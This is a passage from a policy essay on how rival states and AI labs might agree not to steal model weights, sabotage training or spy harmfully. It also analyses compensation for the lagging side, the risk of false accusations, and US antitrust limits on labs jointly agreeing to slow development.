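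An enemy could also use the list to choose targets if the agreement collapsed. India and Pakistan have been less tempted to attack listed sites than AI rivals might be, because neither expects the other's power reactors to make it defenceless. A government that expected a rival's data centre to make it defenceless might ignore the ban. The rule is therefore easier to agree on early, before either country thinks it is about to lose.

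### What the follower would want in return

A ban on stealing weights would apply to both countries, but the country with the better models would benefit more. Suppose being first in AI is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and each country can expect 70 if theft continues. If a working ban gives the leader an 80% chance of finishing first, the leader can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40, or 88, and the follower can expect 52. The ban therefore shifts 18 from the follower to the leader, so no payment between them could leave both better off.

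The result changes if theft also harms both countries, for example because stolen models reach criminals. If that harm takes 10 from each country, each can expect only 60 without a ban. The leader then gains 28 from the ban and the follower loses 8. Both would favor the ban if the leader gave the follower something that each values at between 8 and 28. If the two were level, each would gain 10 from the ban and neither would need compensation.

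The United States could offer China more chip licences or access to safety research. It could also threaten penalties, but the 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft suggests that the effect of a threat can fade. A continuing benefit that the United States could withdraw might work better, although China would need some assurance that the United States would not withdraw it for other reasons.

### Rules that produce false accusations

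A rule that nobody can check may cause new quarrels. Training runs often fail on their own, and Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 failures. If investigators wrongly blamed a foreign attack for one failure in 1,000, they would have a 34% chance of making at least one false accusation during a run with that many. The accusation would be serious even without a ban on sabotage, but with a ban, the accuser would also believe that the rival had broken its word.

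The two governments would need a private place to raise suspicions before publicising them. They could exchange technical evidence and change a disputed practice without conceding anything, as the superpowers did in the 1970s. But when talks are secret, legislatures and the public cannot judge whether officials are overlooking real violations. The Standing Consultative Commission dealt with this by keeping its talks private while American officials briefed committees of Congress.

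A narrower ban would also produce fewer false alarms, because investigators can confirm a missile strike on a data centre much more easily than an attempt to corrupt training data. Mazarr and colleagues suggest that the United States could "go first" by announcing cyber rules it would follow. It could also go first with a narrow ban on physical attacks, although a rival would learn little from the promise until keeping it put the United States at a disadvantage.

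### Spying that reassures

Some espionage makes an agreement safer, because a government that can see its rival is not about to build superintelligence has less reason to panic. For this reason, Mazarr's plan pairs the promise not to attack with better intelligence. Baker and colleagues note that a state may be able to verify an agreement with its own intelligence, without the other state's help. Intelligence findings are harder to share, though, since outsiders cannot easily check them.

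A general ban on espionage would remove a means of verification, and neither government would be likely to comply. A better rule would allow spies to look but forbid them to copy weights or alter a rival's systems. However, one intrusion can serve all these purposes, so a lab that finds a foreign agency in its network may not know whether the agency wanted to read a progress report, steal the model or prepare an attack.

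A lab that limits and records outgoing network traffic has a better chance of distinguishing theft of a model's weights from spying on its progress, because copying a large model's weights could mean moving a terabyte, while a progress report might take a few megabytes. The lab would still have trouble recognising preparations for sabotage, which can leave as little trace as ordinary spying.

### What competition law lets labs promise

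Labs in the United States could jointly adopt several of these rules with little legal risk. Stealing a competitor's files, damaging its systems and paying its staff for secrets are already illegal, so a joint promise not to do these things should not reduce lawful competition.

A promise between labs not to hire each other's staff is much riskier, because companies that stop competing for workers can hold down pay. In 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Google, Apple and four other technology companies over promises not to approach each other's employees. The companies agreed to stop, and in 2015 a judge approved a $415 million settlement between four of them and their workers. Since 2016 the department has warned that it may prosecute such agreements as crimes. A limited restriction can be lawful if a genuine joint project needs it, for example to protect a lab that lends engineers to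 a shared safety team. Labs worried about secrets could instead agree not to ask recruits for their former employers' secrets, without restricting hiring.

Sharing information about dangers probably carries less antitrust risk than a hiring ban, but labs would need to avoid discussing prices, release dates and product plans. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wanted a strong American AI industry but warned against unlawful information-sharing.

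An agreement to slow development carries the greatest antitrust risk, because it resembles an agreement to limit output. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, so a joint slowdown may be unlawful even if its intentions are good. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent even a coordinated pause with verification.

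The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin.

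Six days later, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

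The suit is weakest in its claim that there was an agreement. Executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything, and American courts require more than similar behaviour to find an agreement. But a detailed pact with limits and inspectors would give the subscribers the evidence they may now lack, so a more binding slowdown would carry greater legal risk.

Officials showed little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support one for such powerful companies. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and permission to agree on limits. The Trump administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump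 Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown could reduce accidents but also protect the leading labs from smaller competitors.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the FTC have an opportunity to provide it because, as the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) notes, they are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. In 2014 the two agencies reassured companies that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, and they could give similar reassurance about sharing information on dangerous AI capabilities.

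Guidance would help most with safety testing and warnings. It would help less with a slowdown because it does not bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers, and the waiver Amodei requested might not bind them either unless Congress passed it. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. But officials would have to supervise the labs' meetings, and a law written to increase production is an awkward basis for a slowdown. A federal law that set the same limits for every lab would avoid the need for an agreement between competitors.
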